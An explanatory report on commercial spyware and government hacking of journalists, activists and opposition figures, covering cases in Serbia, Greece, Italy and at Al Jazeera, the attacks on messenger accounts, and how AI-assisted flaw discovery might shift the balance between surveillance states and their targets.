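# Automated exploit discovery and the balance between surveillance states and the people they target

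## How do governments break into phones, and what would a shift in power mean?

In government hacking, a state's police, intelligence service or military secretly breaks into someone's computer or phone, usually to read what is on it or listen to its owner. Many governments do this, including democracies. The most intrusive kind relies on software flaws that the device's maker has not yet found or fixed. Here, a "surveillance state" is any government that secretly hacks journalists, activists, lawyers, opposition politicians or others because of their work. Security professionals call these people "at-risk users".

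Finding an exploitable flaw in a phone's software has traditionally taken scarce specialists a long time. AI models now do part of that work. In April 2026 Richard Horne, head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), warned that the most advanced models were already helping adversaries find and exploit flaws at scale, according to The Record's *UK cyber agency handling four major incidents a week* (2026). Phone makers can run the same kind of model over their own code and fix the flaws it finds. It is therefore an open question whether easier discovery helps governments or the people they hack, and the answer depends on how a break-in works.

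### A reporter's phone

A reporter's messaging app may build a small preview of a picture before the reporter opens the message. A programming mistake in the preview code could let a malformed picture make the phone run instructions hidden in the file. Such a mistake is called a vulnerability, or flaw, and it may exist for years without harming anyone. A picture crafted to trigger the mistake and run particular instructions is an exploit.

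One exploit rarely gets an attacker very far, because modern phones keep each app in its own compartment. Control of the preview code gives access to what the messaging app can reach, and often less. To get at the microphone and the other apps, the attacker needs a second flaw to escape the compartment, and perhaps a third to control the operating system's core. Several exploits used in sequence are called an exploit chain. *Look What You Made Us Patch*, a yearly count for Google by Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues (2026), reported several chains from 2025 that used three or more flaws, and attributed this partly to new protections that had blocked simpler attacks. Other attackers used a single flaw and settled for access to one app. If the phone maker repairs one flaw in a chain, the attack stops working until the attacker finds a substitute.

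A zero-day is a flaw that attackers use before a fix is publicly available, so called because the maker has had zero days to repair it. Charrier and colleagues tracked 90 of them in 2025, including 15 in mobile operating systems. The true number is higher, but unknown, because some attacks go unnoticed. Once the maker publishes a fix, the flaw becomes an n-day, where n is the number of days since publication. Attackers can still use the flaw on the reporter's phone until the phone installs the update, and they can now locate it by examining the fix. The patch gap is the time between a fix's publication and its installation on a given device.

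Many attacks require the victim to tap a link or open a file. The attack on the preview code is a zero-click attack, which needs no action from the victim, because the phone builds the preview by itself. John Scott-Railton, a senior researcher at the Citizen Lab, a University of Toronto group that investigates digital attacks on civil society, told US lawmakers that phone users could do little or nothing to protect themselves from a zero-click attack (*John Scott-Railton Delivers Testimony to House Permanent Select Committee on Intelligence*, 2022). Such attacks are still in use. eSecurity Planet's *AdFection Zero-Click Spyware Attack Hits Al Jazeera* (2026) describes infections that reached Al Jazeera through targeted online advertisements.

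### From the wire to the device

Governments could once wiretap a phone without breaking into it. *Lawful Hacking* (Bellovin, Blaze and colleagues, 2013) describes how an officer would connect a tape recorder to a single pair of wires. By the 1990s, mobile phones and a growing number of telephone companies had made wiretapping more complicated, but a company could still hand over a conversation if a court ordered it to.

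End-to-end encryption stops governments from reading messages in transit. The sender's phone scrambles each message with keys that only the phones in the conversation hold, so neither the company that runs the service nor a spy who taps the cable can read it. Records of who contacted whom may still be available, but a government that wants to read the messages has to get them from one of the phones.

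Spyware on a phone reads messages after the phone has decrypted them for its owner, so it does not need to break the encryption. Scott-Railton lists WhatsApp and Signal messages, photographs, notes, contacts and email among the data one leading product can reach. The operator can also secretly switch on the microphone or camera, and can copy the tokens that keep the phone signed in to cloud accounts, so access to those accounts may continue long after the spyware is gone. Unlike a wiretap on an old telephone line, which captured only calls made after it began, spyware also exposes years of stored correspondence.

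Some officials have instead wanted a law that obliges companies to build in access for the police. Christopher Wray, then director of the FBI, argued in 2018 that a society able to develop driverless cars could surely design devices that protect data and still give police access under a court order. In *The ongoing crypto wars*, Preneel contrasts this with the case that Abelson, Anderson and thirteen other computer scientists made in 2015 in *Keys Under Doormats*. They argued that built-in access adds complexity and so weakens security for everyone, invites abuse by undemocratic governments, and will not catch clever criminals, who can use something else.

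Some of the best advocates of police hacking were these opponents of built-in access. Bellovin and colleagues proposed that police exploit flaws that already exist instead of asking companies to create new ones. The security writer Bruce Schneier agreed, arguing in *Security Risks of Government Hacking* (2018) that a backdoor leaves everybody exposed and often stays secret, while someone will usually disclose and patch an ordinary flaw eventually. His condition, which he admitted was a lot to ask, was that police report every flaw they find and use it only until the patch arrives. Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor who had doubted that lawful hacking would be enough, said on a Lawfare podcast that it had turned out more robust than he expected.

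### Five ways to get access

The oldest way for a state to break into phones is to employ its own researchers. Scott-Railton counts the United States, Britain, France, Israel, Russia, China and Australia among the states able to do this. These states have a steady supply of graduates in computer science and cryptography, and some have domestic firms that sell only to them and a few allies. The Intercept (2015) described how GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, reverse-engineered commercial software to look for flaws it could exploit. That work had given it access to "almost any user of the internet" in Pakistan.

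Governments without such staff can buy from a spyware vendor, a company that sells tools to break into and monitor devices. Google calls these firms commercial surveillance vendors. *Mythical Beasts and Where to Find Them* (Roberts, Herr and colleagues, 2024) lists what a vendor may supply: the exploits, the spyware they install, the systems that control it, and training and support. The customer doesn't need to understand the flaws, but it relies on the vendor to keep finding new ones as phone makers fix the old ones. In 2025, for the first time since Google began counting, Charrier and colleagues attributed more zero-days to these vendors and their customers than to traditional state espionage groups.

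Exploit brokers buy flaws or exploits from the researchers who found them and sell them to governments, vendors or other brokers, as *Mythical Beasts* (Roberts, Graham and Renwick-Archibold, 2026) explains, drawing on anonymous interviews with people in the trade. The buyer still has to assemble a working attack from these parts, so brokers suit a government that has some engineers but too few to find everything themselves. Resellers, a separate business, repackage a finished product, add training and technical support, and often operate from countries with loose export rules.

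In forensic extraction, the authorities already hold the phone, perhaps after an arrest or a border check, and use special equipment to unlock and copy it. Roberts, Herr and colleagues leave such tools out of their definition of spyware, which covers only remote access. But extraction, like spyware, often relies on security flaws. An iPhone that nobody has used for 72 hours restarts itself into a more secure state, and Schneier (2026) relayed a report that the maker of GrayKey, an unlocking tool popular with police, had found a way around this. The equipment is also hard to keep from abusive customers. Krapiva and Oribhabor (2026) report in *Russia used Cellebrite tech to hack prominent activist* that Russian authorities used a Cellebrite tool on the phone of the activist Andrey Pivovarov after the company said it had stopped selling to Russia.

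The last route may need no software flaw. An attacker poses as the messaging app's support desk, or as a colleague, and persuades the reporter to share a login code or approve a new device on the account. The software then works as designed but lets the attacker in. Repairing the preview code would not have helped, and at-risk users could still be attacked this way even if their phones had no flaws.

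### The stated purpose and the people targeted

Governments and vendors justify phone hacking as a way to fight terrorism and serious crime, and the justification has some merit. French investigators broke into EncroChat, a network of encrypted phones whose customers were almost all criminals, and let police see their conversations. But the same exploit can be used to investigate drug crime and to spy on dissidents. According to the newsletter This Week in Security (2026), in its summary of the investigation, the French used an Android exploit that NSO Group, an Israeli spyware vendor, had earlier used to install its own spyware on people's phones.

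It is hard to establish how often spyware serves each purpose. Roberts, Herr and colleagues accept that spyware under real oversight may benefit the public, but note that few governments have tried to show the range of its legitimate uses. Successful investigations stay secret while researchers publish the abuses they find, so the public record leans towards abuse. Secrecy cannot explain all of that imbalance, though. Vendors usually call the known abuses aberrations, but Scott-Railton replied that a decade of discoveries had revealed abuse wherever hacking tools were sold widely. He added that a substantial share of the targeting his group had examined appeared to be states spying on one another, which also has little to do with fighting crime.

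The known victims in civil society are mostly journalists, activists and opposition politicians, but people in other roles have been targeted too. Citizen Lab's *Targeting Democracy* (2026) identified the rector of the University of Belgrade, a prominent supporter of Serbia's student movement, as a victim of spyware that year. A prosecutor who had investigated official corruption received a warning from Apple that someone had targeted him.

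### Four measures of power

"Power" here means governments' practical ability to get into at-risk users' phones and keep getting in. Four quantities describe it. They don't measure whether a given use is justified, since a change that helps a government read a murderer's messages also helps it read a reporter's.

The number of governments that can break into phones has probably risen, but the figures are imprecise. *State-purchased spyware prevalent* (SC Media, 2023) reports an NCSC estimate that more than 80 countries had acquired commercial spyware over the previous ten years. Breaking Defense (2025) quoted the head of the US counterintelligence centre as saying that "nearly 100" had bought phone spyware and were using it. British intelligence gave about the same figure in 2026, according to SC Media UK's *State hackers eclipse criminal gangs in UK attacks*, but for commercial intrusion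 tools in general. These are all intelligence estimates with unpublished methods, and they count a country the same way whether it can enter any new phone or only old models. Around half the world's states are already included, so an increase in what each can do may matter more than a few additional countries gaining access.

The cost of each target differs from the price of the system. Vendors often license spyware by the number of phones a customer may monitor at once. Scott-Railton found signs that customers infect a phone briefly, leave, and reuse the licence on another phone. If each infection lasted a week, ten licences would cover up to 520 infections in a year. He mentions one journalist in El Salvador whose phone was hacked more than forty times. Most of the expense comes before the first target, and each further one adds little beyond staff time and some risk that an investigator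 will catch the exploit. High costs limit how many people a government hacks. When costs fall, a government that used to hack only the leader of the opposition can afford to hack the campaign staff as well.

The third quantity is how long access lasts before a fix ends it. This period starts when an attacker has a working exploit chain and ends when the target's phone installs a fix for one of the flaws in the chain. It includes the time the flaw stays secret from the phone maker and the patch gap, which is the time between the fix's release and its installation on the phone. Phone makers can shorten the first part by finding flaws sooner, but the second depends on how updates reach a particular phone and whether its owner installs them. The length of access matters more because governments tend to infect phones briefly and repeatedly. They need a chain that still works each time, so a fix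 can protect even people whose phones they have already entered.

The last factor is how likely an attack is to be detected and to bring consequences. Apple's warnings have become one of the main ways attacks are detected, and This Week in Security reported in August 2026 that the company had alerted an "unprecedented" number of users, which could mean more attacks or better detection. Consequences can be slow even after an attack is detected. *Spied on by governments with Israeli spyware* (Rijtano, 2026) found that a journalist in Greece waited almost five years for a ruling that acknowledged the hacking of his phone; the court convicted four executives linked to the vendor. The European Parliament asked in 2023 for a fund to cover victims' legal costs and for free technical help, but neither existed three years later. Penalties on a vendor may also not reach its customers. According to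 the Carnegie Endowment (2023), governments took their business to other firms when the United States blacklisted NSO Group and drove it close to bankruptcy.

The four quantities can move in opposite directions. Suppose an exploit chain lasts a year, and AI then halves its price. If phone makers use the same models to find and fix the flaws it exploits in six months, a government has to buy two chains a year and spends the same as before. The reporter is better off only if the second chain arrives late and leaves the government without a working chain for some weeks. But a poorer government that could not afford a year of access can now buy six months, perhaps enough to cover an election.

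## What does the record of commercial spyware show?

The public knows about commercial spyware only from operations that somebody caught, but the known cases span ten years and several vendors. In Serbia, investigators have examined phones from the same movement in successive cases. This record is enough to check vendors' claims about their customers and to ask what limited governments before AI could find software flaws for them.

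### Pegasus, from one activist to an election campaign

Researchers first discovered Pegasus, NSO Group's phone spyware, in 2016, when someone tried to use it on Ahmed Mansoor, a pro-democracy activist in the United Arab Emirates. Citizen Lab's *Targeted Threats* records that in Mexico, a Pegasus operator targeted the journalist Griselda Triana in the days after the murder of her husband, Javier Valdez Cárdenas, also a journalist. In 2020 Pegasus operators hacked the iPhones of dozens of Al Jazeera journalists.

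The Serbian cases began with a failed attack. On 30 October 2023 Apple warned two critics of the Serbian government that state-sponsored attackers might have targeted their iPhones. They went to the SHARE Foundation, a Serbian digital rights group, which brought in forensic labs abroad. Citizen Lab's *Spyware Targeting Against Serbian Civil Society* (2023) dated the attack to around 16 August. Both phones had Apple's latest software, which the researchers credited with keeping the attackers out, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *CSOs expose the targeting of Serbian pro-democracy activists with spyware*. Amnesty International, whose Security Lab had also examined the phones, later attributed the attempt to Pegasus.

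In February 2025 two journalists at BIRN, an investigative news outlet, received suspicious messages on the chat app Viber from the same unknown Serbian number. Amnesty International's *Serbia* (2025) linked the messages to Pegasus. Amnesty had now found the spyware used against Serbian civil society three times in two years. It presented the findings to NSO in March.

Citizen Lab's *Pegasus Spyware Infection of Serbian Pro-Democracy Student Activist* (2026) describes a zero-click attack on iMessage, Apple's messaging service, that infected the iPhone of a member of Serbia's student movement between December 2025 and January 2026. The movement had grown out of protests over a fatal collapse at a railway station. The researchers believe that Apple had fixed the flaw by iOS 18.4.1, which came out in April 2025, according to The Hacker News' *Pegasus Zero-Click Spyware Exploit Infects Serbian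 Student Movement Member's iPhone* (2026). If they are right about the version, the student's phone had not installed a fix that was more than seven months old, and the attackers would have needed only an n-day, an exploit for a flaw that had already been patched.

The student was one of at least 14 people in Serbia whom SHARE Foundation (2026) identified as spyware targets since the start of the year. They included an opposition member of parliament and an opposition local councillor, and the attacks coincided with local elections on 29 March. Two of the 14 had a different product on their phones, a new version of NoviSpy, which unlike Pegasus requires physical access to the phone. Police had taken one of the two phones when they brought its owner in for questioning.

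On 19 October, six days before a snap parliamentary election, Citizen Lab announced that someone had infected the iPhone of Vladan Đokić, rector of the University of Belgrade, with Pegasus in 2026. This was another zero-click attack. The Hacker News' *Pegasus Spyware Infection Confirmed on Serbian University Rector's iPhone Days Before Election* (2026) notes that the researchers did not give a more specific date, identify the attacker, or establish what data, if any, the attacker took. Đokić called the infection "another attempt of intimidation" and demanded an independent investigation. Police had raided his offices in March and taken computers and servers.

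No one has proved that the Serbian government was behind the Pegasus attacks. Neither the government nor NSO responded to questions from Reuters in September, according to *More than a dozen Serbians targeted with mercenary spyware* (Vicens, 2026). A legal expert at a Serbian watchdog group told Reuters that using such software without a reasoned court decision is a crime in Serbia, and that she knew of no such decision. Serbia's intelligence agency, the BIA, responded to earlier findings by saying that it worked "exclusively in accordance with the laws" and would not comment on "nonsensical allegations" (Associated Press, 2024).

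### Predator and the Greek trial

Intellexa, a group of companies with roots in Israel and Greece, sells spyware called Predator. A scandal broke in Greece in 2022, when the journalist Thanasis Koukakis learned that someone had infected his phone with Predator the year before. Technicians at the European Parliament then found that Nikos Androulakis, a member of the Parliament and the leader of a Greek opposition party, had received a Predator link on his phone but had not clicked it. The head of Greece's intelligence service and a senior aide to the prime minister resigned, but the government denied ever using Predator.

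Security Boulevard's *Spyware Makers Topped Google's List of Zero-Day Exploits for the First Time* reports that a Greek court found three Intellexa executives and a businessman guilty in the criminal case in late February 2026. One of them, Sara Hamou, who had managed Intellexa's corporate network, was sentenced to eight years in prison and can appeal the sentence. The court convicted people who supplied the spyware, none of them government officials, and did not determine who had ordered its use.

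Intellexa stayed in business despite the scandal and American sanctions. In December 2025 Google sent warnings to every account it knew Intellexa's customers had targeted since 2023. There were several hundred, in countries including Pakistan, Kazakhstan, Angola, Egypt, Uzbekistan, Saudi Arabia and Tajikistan, according to the extracts in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Google warns that "several hundred accounts" have been allegedly targeted* (2025). The number of people targeted may be smaller, since one person may have several accounts, and the figure covers attempts, not just successful infections.

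Most of the attacks began with a single-use link sent to the target through an encrypted messaging app. The exploit is harder to catch this way because an investigator who opens the link later finds nothing. A few customers instead used online advertisements to identify targets and send them to Intellexa's servers. Google and its partners found the companies that Intellexa had set up to buy the advertisements, and the partners closed those companies' accounts.

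Amnesty International's *To Catch a Predator* (2025) draws on internal material leaked from Intellexa. Amnesty's technologists found that it matched forensic evidence they had never published. A forger could not have copied those details from public reports, so the match is good evidence that the files are genuine.

### Spyware in an advertisement

In October 2026 Citizen Lab and Confiant, a security company specialising in online advertising, published parallel investigations of an Israeli firm called Discover-Tech. The firm presented itself as an ordinary advertising business, and Google had listed it as an approved vendor since 2020. According to Citizen Lab's *Exposing AdFection Executive Summary* (2026), its real business was connecting spyware companies to the advertising system. The researchers were highly confident that it had delivered spyware made by Candiru, another Israeli vendor,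 to devices at Al Jazeera. Leaked company documents had described this kind of attack before, but nobody had shown that it had been used on real victims' devices.

The Hacker News' *Citizen Lab Traces Zero-Click Candiru Spyware Infections at Al Jazeera* (2026) explains how the attack worked. When a Discover-Tech advertisement loaded in a browser or app, it sent the device's advertising ID and internet address to the company's server. If the device belonged to a target, the server sent back attack code. Otherwise it sent nothing. The user did not have to click, and sometimes the advertisement loaded out of sight. The advertisement itself contained no attack code, so the advertising networks had nothing harmful to detect.

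Reports differ on the scale of the attacks. The Hacker News and the Committee to Protect Journalists' *Israeli ad-tech firm enables spyware targeting* (2026) both report that at least 45 Al Jazeera devices were targeted in 2024 and 2025. Smalley (2026), in *Zero-click spyware infecting devices through online ads, researchers say*, writes that the advertisements infected devices used by at least 45 journalists. Citizen Lab found infections at the network, but the more cautious reading is that the spyware targeted at least 45 devices and infected some of them.

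The advertisements reached far more people. Smalley reports that they appeared on nearly 200,000 websites over four months and directed millions of devices to Candiru's servers, probably for tracking and reconnaissance. Confiant found signs that the advertisements had loaded on networks at the US Department of Defense and the International Criminal Court. Loading an advertisement does not by itself show that a device was compromised, and the researchers did not say how many officials' devices the attackers compromised, if any. They also did not name the government behind the Al Jazeera operation. Google and an advertising trade group removed Discover-Tech from their vendor lists in early October, after the researchers shared their findings.

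### How a case comes to light

Many recent cases start with a threat notification from Apple, which the company sends when it detects activity consistent with a mercenary spyware attack. On 13 August 2026 it notified users in 110 countries, and it has now warned people in more than 150, Vicens reports. Google warns account holders about government-backed attacks, and WhatsApp has also sent warnings, including to people targeted with spyware from Paragon, another vendor. These companies can look for attacks across all their users, which no outside lab can do.

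A notification is strong evidence that someone targeted a phone, but it does not show whether the attack succeeded or who was responsible. To find out whether it succeeded, the owner needs a forensic lab, where specialists search the phone's logs and other records for traces like those the same spyware has left elsewhere. Often a second lab checks the result independently, as Amnesty did in the Serbian cases of 2023. Labs publish their findings only with the victim's consent, and they keep some details private. For this reason, Citizen Lab withheld the exact date of the Serbian student's infection.

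The evidence differs among the 14 Serbian cases. Twelve of the people came forward after a warning from Apple. By September, Citizen Lab had confirmed Pegasus on one of their phones, and investigators presumed the other 11 were infected. The other two cases involved NoviSpy and did not start with a company's warning. SHARE's specialists found the spyware on one phone that the police had held and on another after a television channel had broadcast private messages from it. Without the broadcast, the second owner might never have had the phone checked.

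When there is no warning, researchers can sometimes start from internet traffic. Citizen Lab's *Hooking Candiru* (2021) describes how researchers used traffic data to identify a computer that seemed to be infected. They contacted its owner, a politically active person in Western Europe, and recovered the spyware from a copy of the hard drive. Their findings later helped with an investigation at Al Jazeera. Al Jazeera's traffic logs showed infected devices contacting a Discover-Tech server, then a Candiru server that screened them, then a server that controlled the spyware, always in that order. Al Jazeera also recovered a program file from one Windows computer, and its code used the same distinctive techniques as the 2021 spyware. The researchers never obtained the exploit used to break into the devices, so they inferred that step from how the rest of the system worked.

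Investigators can identify a spyware product much more easily than the customer using it, and when they have identified the customer, an operator's carelessness has usually helped. Amnesty found in 2024 that the original NoviSpy sent stolen data to an internet address belonging to the BIA. Uzbekistan's security service tested Candiru's spyware on computers running Kaspersky antivirus software to see whether it would be detected, and had set up the spyware to communicate through an official government domain. According to Recorded Future's *Tracking Candiru’s DevilsTongue Spyware in Multiple Countries*, Kaspersky detected the spyware, and the discovery led researchers to other Candiru customers, including Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates.

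These methods miss many infections. Someone who never receives a warning has little reason to hand over a phone for testing, and many countries have no group like SHARE to take it. A lab can confirm one infection without being able to rule out others, as Citizen Lab acknowledged about the student's phone. Amnesty says the people who built the new NoviSpy made specific efforts to keep experts from detecting it. Warnings can also come late. Apple's warning reached the student at least six months after the infection Citizen Lab dated, and more than four months after the local elections.

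### Ninety zero-days

In Google's annual count, which covers flaws rather than victims, Charrier and colleagues tracked 90 zero-days in 2025. They attributed 42 to a type of attacker: 18 to spyware vendors and their customers, 15 to state espionage groups and nine to criminals after money.

Some outlets print 15 and 12 for the same comparison. According to SecurityWeek, Google was confident about 15 of the vendors' zero-days and 12 of the states', and marked three more in each group as "likely". Computer Weekly used only the firm attributions, while The Record's *Google says 90 zero-days exploited in 2025 as commercial vendor activity grows* (2026) included the likely ones, which gives 18 and 15. The number 15 is therefore the vendors' count in one article and the states' count in the other.

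Vendors lead by three on either version, a thin margin given that Google could not attribute 48 of the 90. The order would reverse if states had used four more of those 48 than vendors had. For at-risk users, the technology each group attacks matters more than the overall ranking. State espionage groups concentrated on routers, firewalls and similar equipment at the edge of organisations' networks, while vendors focused on phones and browsers.

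The 2025 count misses attacks that nobody noticed. It also covers only flaws that already have a fix, so it excludes any zero-day still in secret use. Researchers sometimes recover only part of an exploit chain. Roberts and colleagues cite a case from Google's 2023 count in which analysts caught the Chrome exploit that began a Candiru attack on Windows but none of the exploits that followed. Nobody recovered the exploit used in the Al Jazeera operation against at least 45 devices, so Google had no captured code from which to identify a flaw. Charrier and colleagues also believe that attackers have become better at hiding, which may explain part of the fall in browser zero-days.

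Changes from year to year are hard to interpret for the same reasons. The count of mobile zero-days rose from nine in 2024 to 15 in 2025, but researchers also recovered more complete chains in 2025, and a chain of three flaws adds three to the total even if it serves one attack. The count excludes n-days, so if Citizen Lab is right about the iOS version, the attack on the Serbian student would not have added to it.

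### The vendors' defence

NSO maintains that its spyware is for fighting terrorism and crime, that it sells only to governments, and that it stops any abuse it discovers. Other vendors make similar arguments. Google's *Buying Spying*, a 2024 study of the industry, is hostile to the trade but accepts that spyware is used against few people compared with other kinds of cyberattack. The small number of targets is consistent with governments using spyware against serious criminals.

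The claim about customers holds up fairly well. Clement Lecigne, a security engineer at Google, told The Record that most of the vendors his team follows "primarily sell to nation-states". But a vendor that controls who buys its spyware doesn't necessarily control who ends up with the exploits. Google reported in *State-backed attackers and commercial surveillance vendors repeatedly use the same exploits* (Lecigne, 2024) that a Russian-backed hacking group had attacked visitors to Mongolian government websites, and said it suspected the group of using the same exploits as Intellexa and NSO. Fixes were available by then. The overlap doesn't reveal how the group got the exploits. It may have found the flaws itself or copied them from an attack, and vetting customers would not have prevented either.

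The claim about crime and terrorism is harder to reconcile with the known targets. The Mexican case is less clear-cut than it first looks, because an investigator might want to see a murdered man's messages with his wife, but Triana was also a journalist and a court could have asked for her phone. It is much harder to think of a criminal inquiry that would cover a university rector, students, an opposition member of parliament and a local councillor in the same year. Citizen Lab has also found that someone used Pegasus to hack Stelios Kouloglou, a former Member of the European Parliament. These cases show that the vendors' controls failed repeatedly with the kind of target that should have been easiest to recognise, though they don't show what share of all spyware use is abusive.

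NSO's promise to stop abuse is the easiest to test, because we can compare the dates of a complaint and later attacks in Serbia. Amnesty wrote to the company in March 2025 about Pegasus attacks on Serbian journalists. By January 2026 someone had used Pegasus on a Serbian student, and the rector's infection also came in 2026. NSO may have left the same customer connected. A different customer, perhaps a foreign government, may have carried out the later attacks. Or NSO may have investigated the complaint and found no abuse. The company has records that would show which explanation is correct, but it has not published them. In January 2026 it said it would work with clients to address potential violations.

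### What limited governments before AI

A lack of money, working exploits or political will could have kept governments from hacking more people, as could fear of exposure. The cases provide more evidence about some of these limits than others.

Spyware vendors had already lowered the cost of getting started. James Sadowski, an analyst at Google, told Decipher (*Google*, 2026) that these capabilities once took immense investment to develop and that vendors now sell them as complete packages. Cost still seems to have limited how many people a customer could hack. Google reported "several hundred" Intellexa targets. If that means 500, spread evenly over the seven countries it named and almost three years, Intellexa's customers targeted about 25 accounts per country per year. Google counted only the targets it knew of, so the true number is higher, but it would have to be many times higher to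 amount to mass surveillance.

Known attacks are a poor guide to how willing governments are to use spyware on their critics, because they leave out any government that has spyware but chooses not to use it that way. The governments that investigators have caught show little sign of reluctance. In Serbia, for example, the targeting of the opposition peaked around elections, when exposure would presumably have been most embarrassing.

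Public exposure has not stopped the attacks in Serbia. Researchers published findings about them in 2023, 2024 and 2025, and the largest wave on record came in 2026. The criminal complaints over the 2024 cases are still pending. Greece is the partial exception because two senior officials lost their jobs, but the people who went to trial were not officials.

Another reason attackers take great care to avoid detection is that an exploit loses much of its value once a phone maker has seen it. Intellexa's links worked only once, and Discover-Tech's server sent nothing to devices that were not targets. These precautions would make little sense if spyware vendors could replace a captured exploit cheaply. Infosecurity Magazine's *Predator Spyware Maker Intellexa Evades Sanctions, New Victims Identified* attributes at least 15 of the 70 zero-days Google had documented since 2021 to Intellexa alone.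 A leading vendor could therefore keep replacing its exploits, but only a few times a year as far as anyone can tell.

Two of the Serbian Pegasus attacks also suggest that spyware operators are limited by a shortage of exploits that work on current phones. In 2023 the operator had Pegasus, a target list and evidently the will to attack, but failed because two phones were up to date. Two years later an operator succeeded against a phone that appears to have been missing a fix from the previous spring. Two cases cannot settle the question, and zero-days do compromise phones with the latest software. But of the four limits, this shortage is the only one that demonstrably stopped an attack, and the one that AI-assisted discovery could change most directly. It matters less to a government that can physically obtain the phone. The Serbian police had one student's phone in their custody, and whoever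 installed NoviSpy on it did not need a zero-click exploit.

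## How are encrypted messengers attacked, and how often does it take a zero-day?

Finding flaws more cheaply matters only when an attacker needs one to reach the messages. Public cases involving Signal, WhatsApp and similar apps give a rough idea of how often attackers do.

### Flaws in the messenger or the phone

In 2019 attackers used a flaw in WhatsApp's calling feature to install NSO Group's Pegasus spyware. They called the target's phone, and the attack worked even if the target didn't answer. WhatsApp counted about 1,400 targets and later sued NSO Group. Citizen Lab identified more than 100 of the targets as journalists, human rights defenders and other members of civil society. Most of the others have still not been publicly identified.

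WhatsApp disclosed another campaign in early 2025, this one using Paragon's Graphite spyware. Paragon was founded in Israel and now belongs to American investors. WhatsApp put the number of targets at about 90. One was Francesco Cancellato, editor-in-chief of the Italian news site Fanpage, according to the Committee to Protect Journalists' *Italian investigative journalist Francesco Cancellato targeted with Paragon spyware* (2025). Paragon had promoted its product as an ethical alternative, and it cancelled its contract with the Italian government after the first reports about Cancellato, according to the extracts in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Italy prosecutors confirm activists and journalist targeted with Paragon Solutions spyware*.

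Italian prosecutors did not confirm until March 2026 that a journalist had been hacked with Paragon spyware. In Citizen Lab's *Italian Prosecutors Confirm Journalist Was Hacked with Paragon Spyware* (2026), Scott-Railton asked why earlier official investigations had not confirmed it.

In August 2025 WhatsApp notified fewer than 200 more users of an attack, AP reported. The attackers combined a flaw that let them make a target's WhatsApp process content from a web address of their choosing with another in Apple's operating systems. Donncha Ó Cearbhaill, who heads Amnesty's Security Lab, said the attack required no click and had been going on since the end of May, according to TechRadar's *WhatsApp security warning*. He thought it might have affected other apps too, in which case WhatsApp's fix alone would not have stopped it. Nobody has publicly identified the vendor.

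These three disclosures cover about 1,700 people in six years. That is a minimum, because it excludes attacks that WhatsApp missed and attacks that entered the phone another way, like the iMessage attack in Serbia. Attacks that exploit a flaw don't always need a zero-day, and the one on the Serbian student probably used an n-day.

### Codes, linked devices and counterfeit apps

Signal and WhatsApp let people read their messages on a laptop as well as a phone. The user links the laptop by scanning a code with the phone, and new messages then go to both. In February 2025 Google warned that a hacking group it calls UNC5792 was sending fake invitations to Signal group chats. Anyone who followed the instructions linked the attackers' device to the victim's own Signal account. The encryption still worked, but Signal now treated the attackers' device as one of the victim's.

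Other attackers pose as the app's support staff and ask for the code that the service sends when someone registers an account on a new phone. With that code, and sometimes a PIN, they can move the account to their own phone. The owner is likely to notice because the app stops working, whereas a linked device is easier to miss because the app on the owner's phone keeps working.

Attackers used such methods on a large scale in 2026. They had sent messages to nearly 14,000 selected Signal accounts by January, according to *Signal will in Zukunft stärker vor Phishing warnen* (Reuter, 2026). German agencies warned that the targets included politicians, military officers, diplomats and investigative journalists across Europe (The Record, *Germany warns of state-linked phishing campaign targeting journalists, government officials*). The Dutch intelligence services blamed hackers linked to the Russian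 state for a "large-scale global" operation against Signal and WhatsApp users (eWeek, *Russian-Linked Phishing Campaign Targets Signal, WhatsApp Users*).

The FBI and CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, also blamed Russian intelligence. Their *Russian Intelligence Services Target Commercial Messaging Application Accounts* (2026) says the attackers gained access to thousands of accounts without compromising the encryption or the apps. The German and Dutch agencies likewise found that the attackers relied on deception rather than software flaws. Dividing the thousands of stolen accounts by the 14,000 would not give a valid success rate, because the American figure covers messaging apps in general and a longer period.

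Taking over a Signal account does not by itself expose old messages, because Signal keeps them on the phone and not on its servers. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *FBI Sounds Alarm Over Russian Intelligence Signal Phishing*, by June the attackers had begun asking for backup recovery keys, which unlock the encrypted copy of past messages that some users store online.

Signal responded to the campaign with changes to its app, including stronger warnings, but the attackers have since found new pretexts. h.ua's *Фішингова кампанія через Signal і Telegram націлена на європейських журналістів та активістів* (2026) describes a wave of messages that began by mid-October, in which the senders posed as people the targets knew. On 17 November three journalists at Le Monde received an invitation to a Signal video conference from the account of another European journalist, which the attackers had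 already taken over. Christo Grozev, an investigative journalist known for his work on Russian intelligence, got a message that appeared to come from a German colleague and led to a fake Telegram login page.

At least one executive at a cybersecurity company lost an account in this wave, so knowledge of the subject is not a reliable defence. John Hultquist, Google's chief threat analyst, said that technical details from the French journalists matched the methods of UNC5792, which US authorities link to Russia's security service, the FSB. *Neue Phishing-Angriffe auf Journalisten und Politiker über Signal-Messenger* (Hock, 2026) reported that a second method had reached the German parliament and that the evidence also pointed to Russia.

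Some attackers persuade people to install a counterfeit messenger. In April 2026 WhatsApp notified about 200 users, mainly in Italy, that they had installed a fake version of its iPhone app that was government spyware. The Next Web's *WhatsApp just caught an Italian spyware firm building a fake version* (2026) attributes it to SIO, an Italian vendor that supplies police and intelligence agencies. WhatsApp said the attack involved no flaw in its software, and logged the victims out. The Record's *WhatsApp warns users of fake app used for spyware* notes that a spokesperson would not elaborate on who the victims were, so they may have included criminal suspects. Freedom of the Press Foundation's *Commercial spyware targets Signal, WhatsApp users* reports that CISA has warned of similar impersonation elsewhere, and listed civil society groups in the United States, the Middle East and Europe among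 the likely targets of such attacks and of commercial spyware.

### Phones in police custody

In February 2024 Serbian police brought the journalist Slaviša Milanov to a station after what looked like a routine traffic stop. Officers asked him to leave his phone at reception. When he got it back, its wi-fi and mobile data were off, and he asked Amnesty's Security Lab to examine it. The lab found that someone had unlocked the phone with a tool from Cellebrite, an Israeli company that supplies police forces around the world, and had then installed the spyware NoviSpy. Milanov had not given anyone his passcode, and the police had not told him they wanted to search the phone.

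Amnesty International's *A Digital Prison* (2024) documents NoviSpy infections or attempts against three activists as well as Milanov. In at least two of the cases, whoever installed the spyware first needed Cellebrite's tool to bypass the phone's lock. Technical traces suggested that the Serbian authorities had targeted dozens, possibly hundreds, of devices with NoviSpy over several years, though not necessarily all of them belonged to activists or journalists. Norway had donated the Cellebrite tool to the Serbian interior ministry, according to EDRi's *14 students and opposition politicians targeted by spyware in Serbia* (2026).

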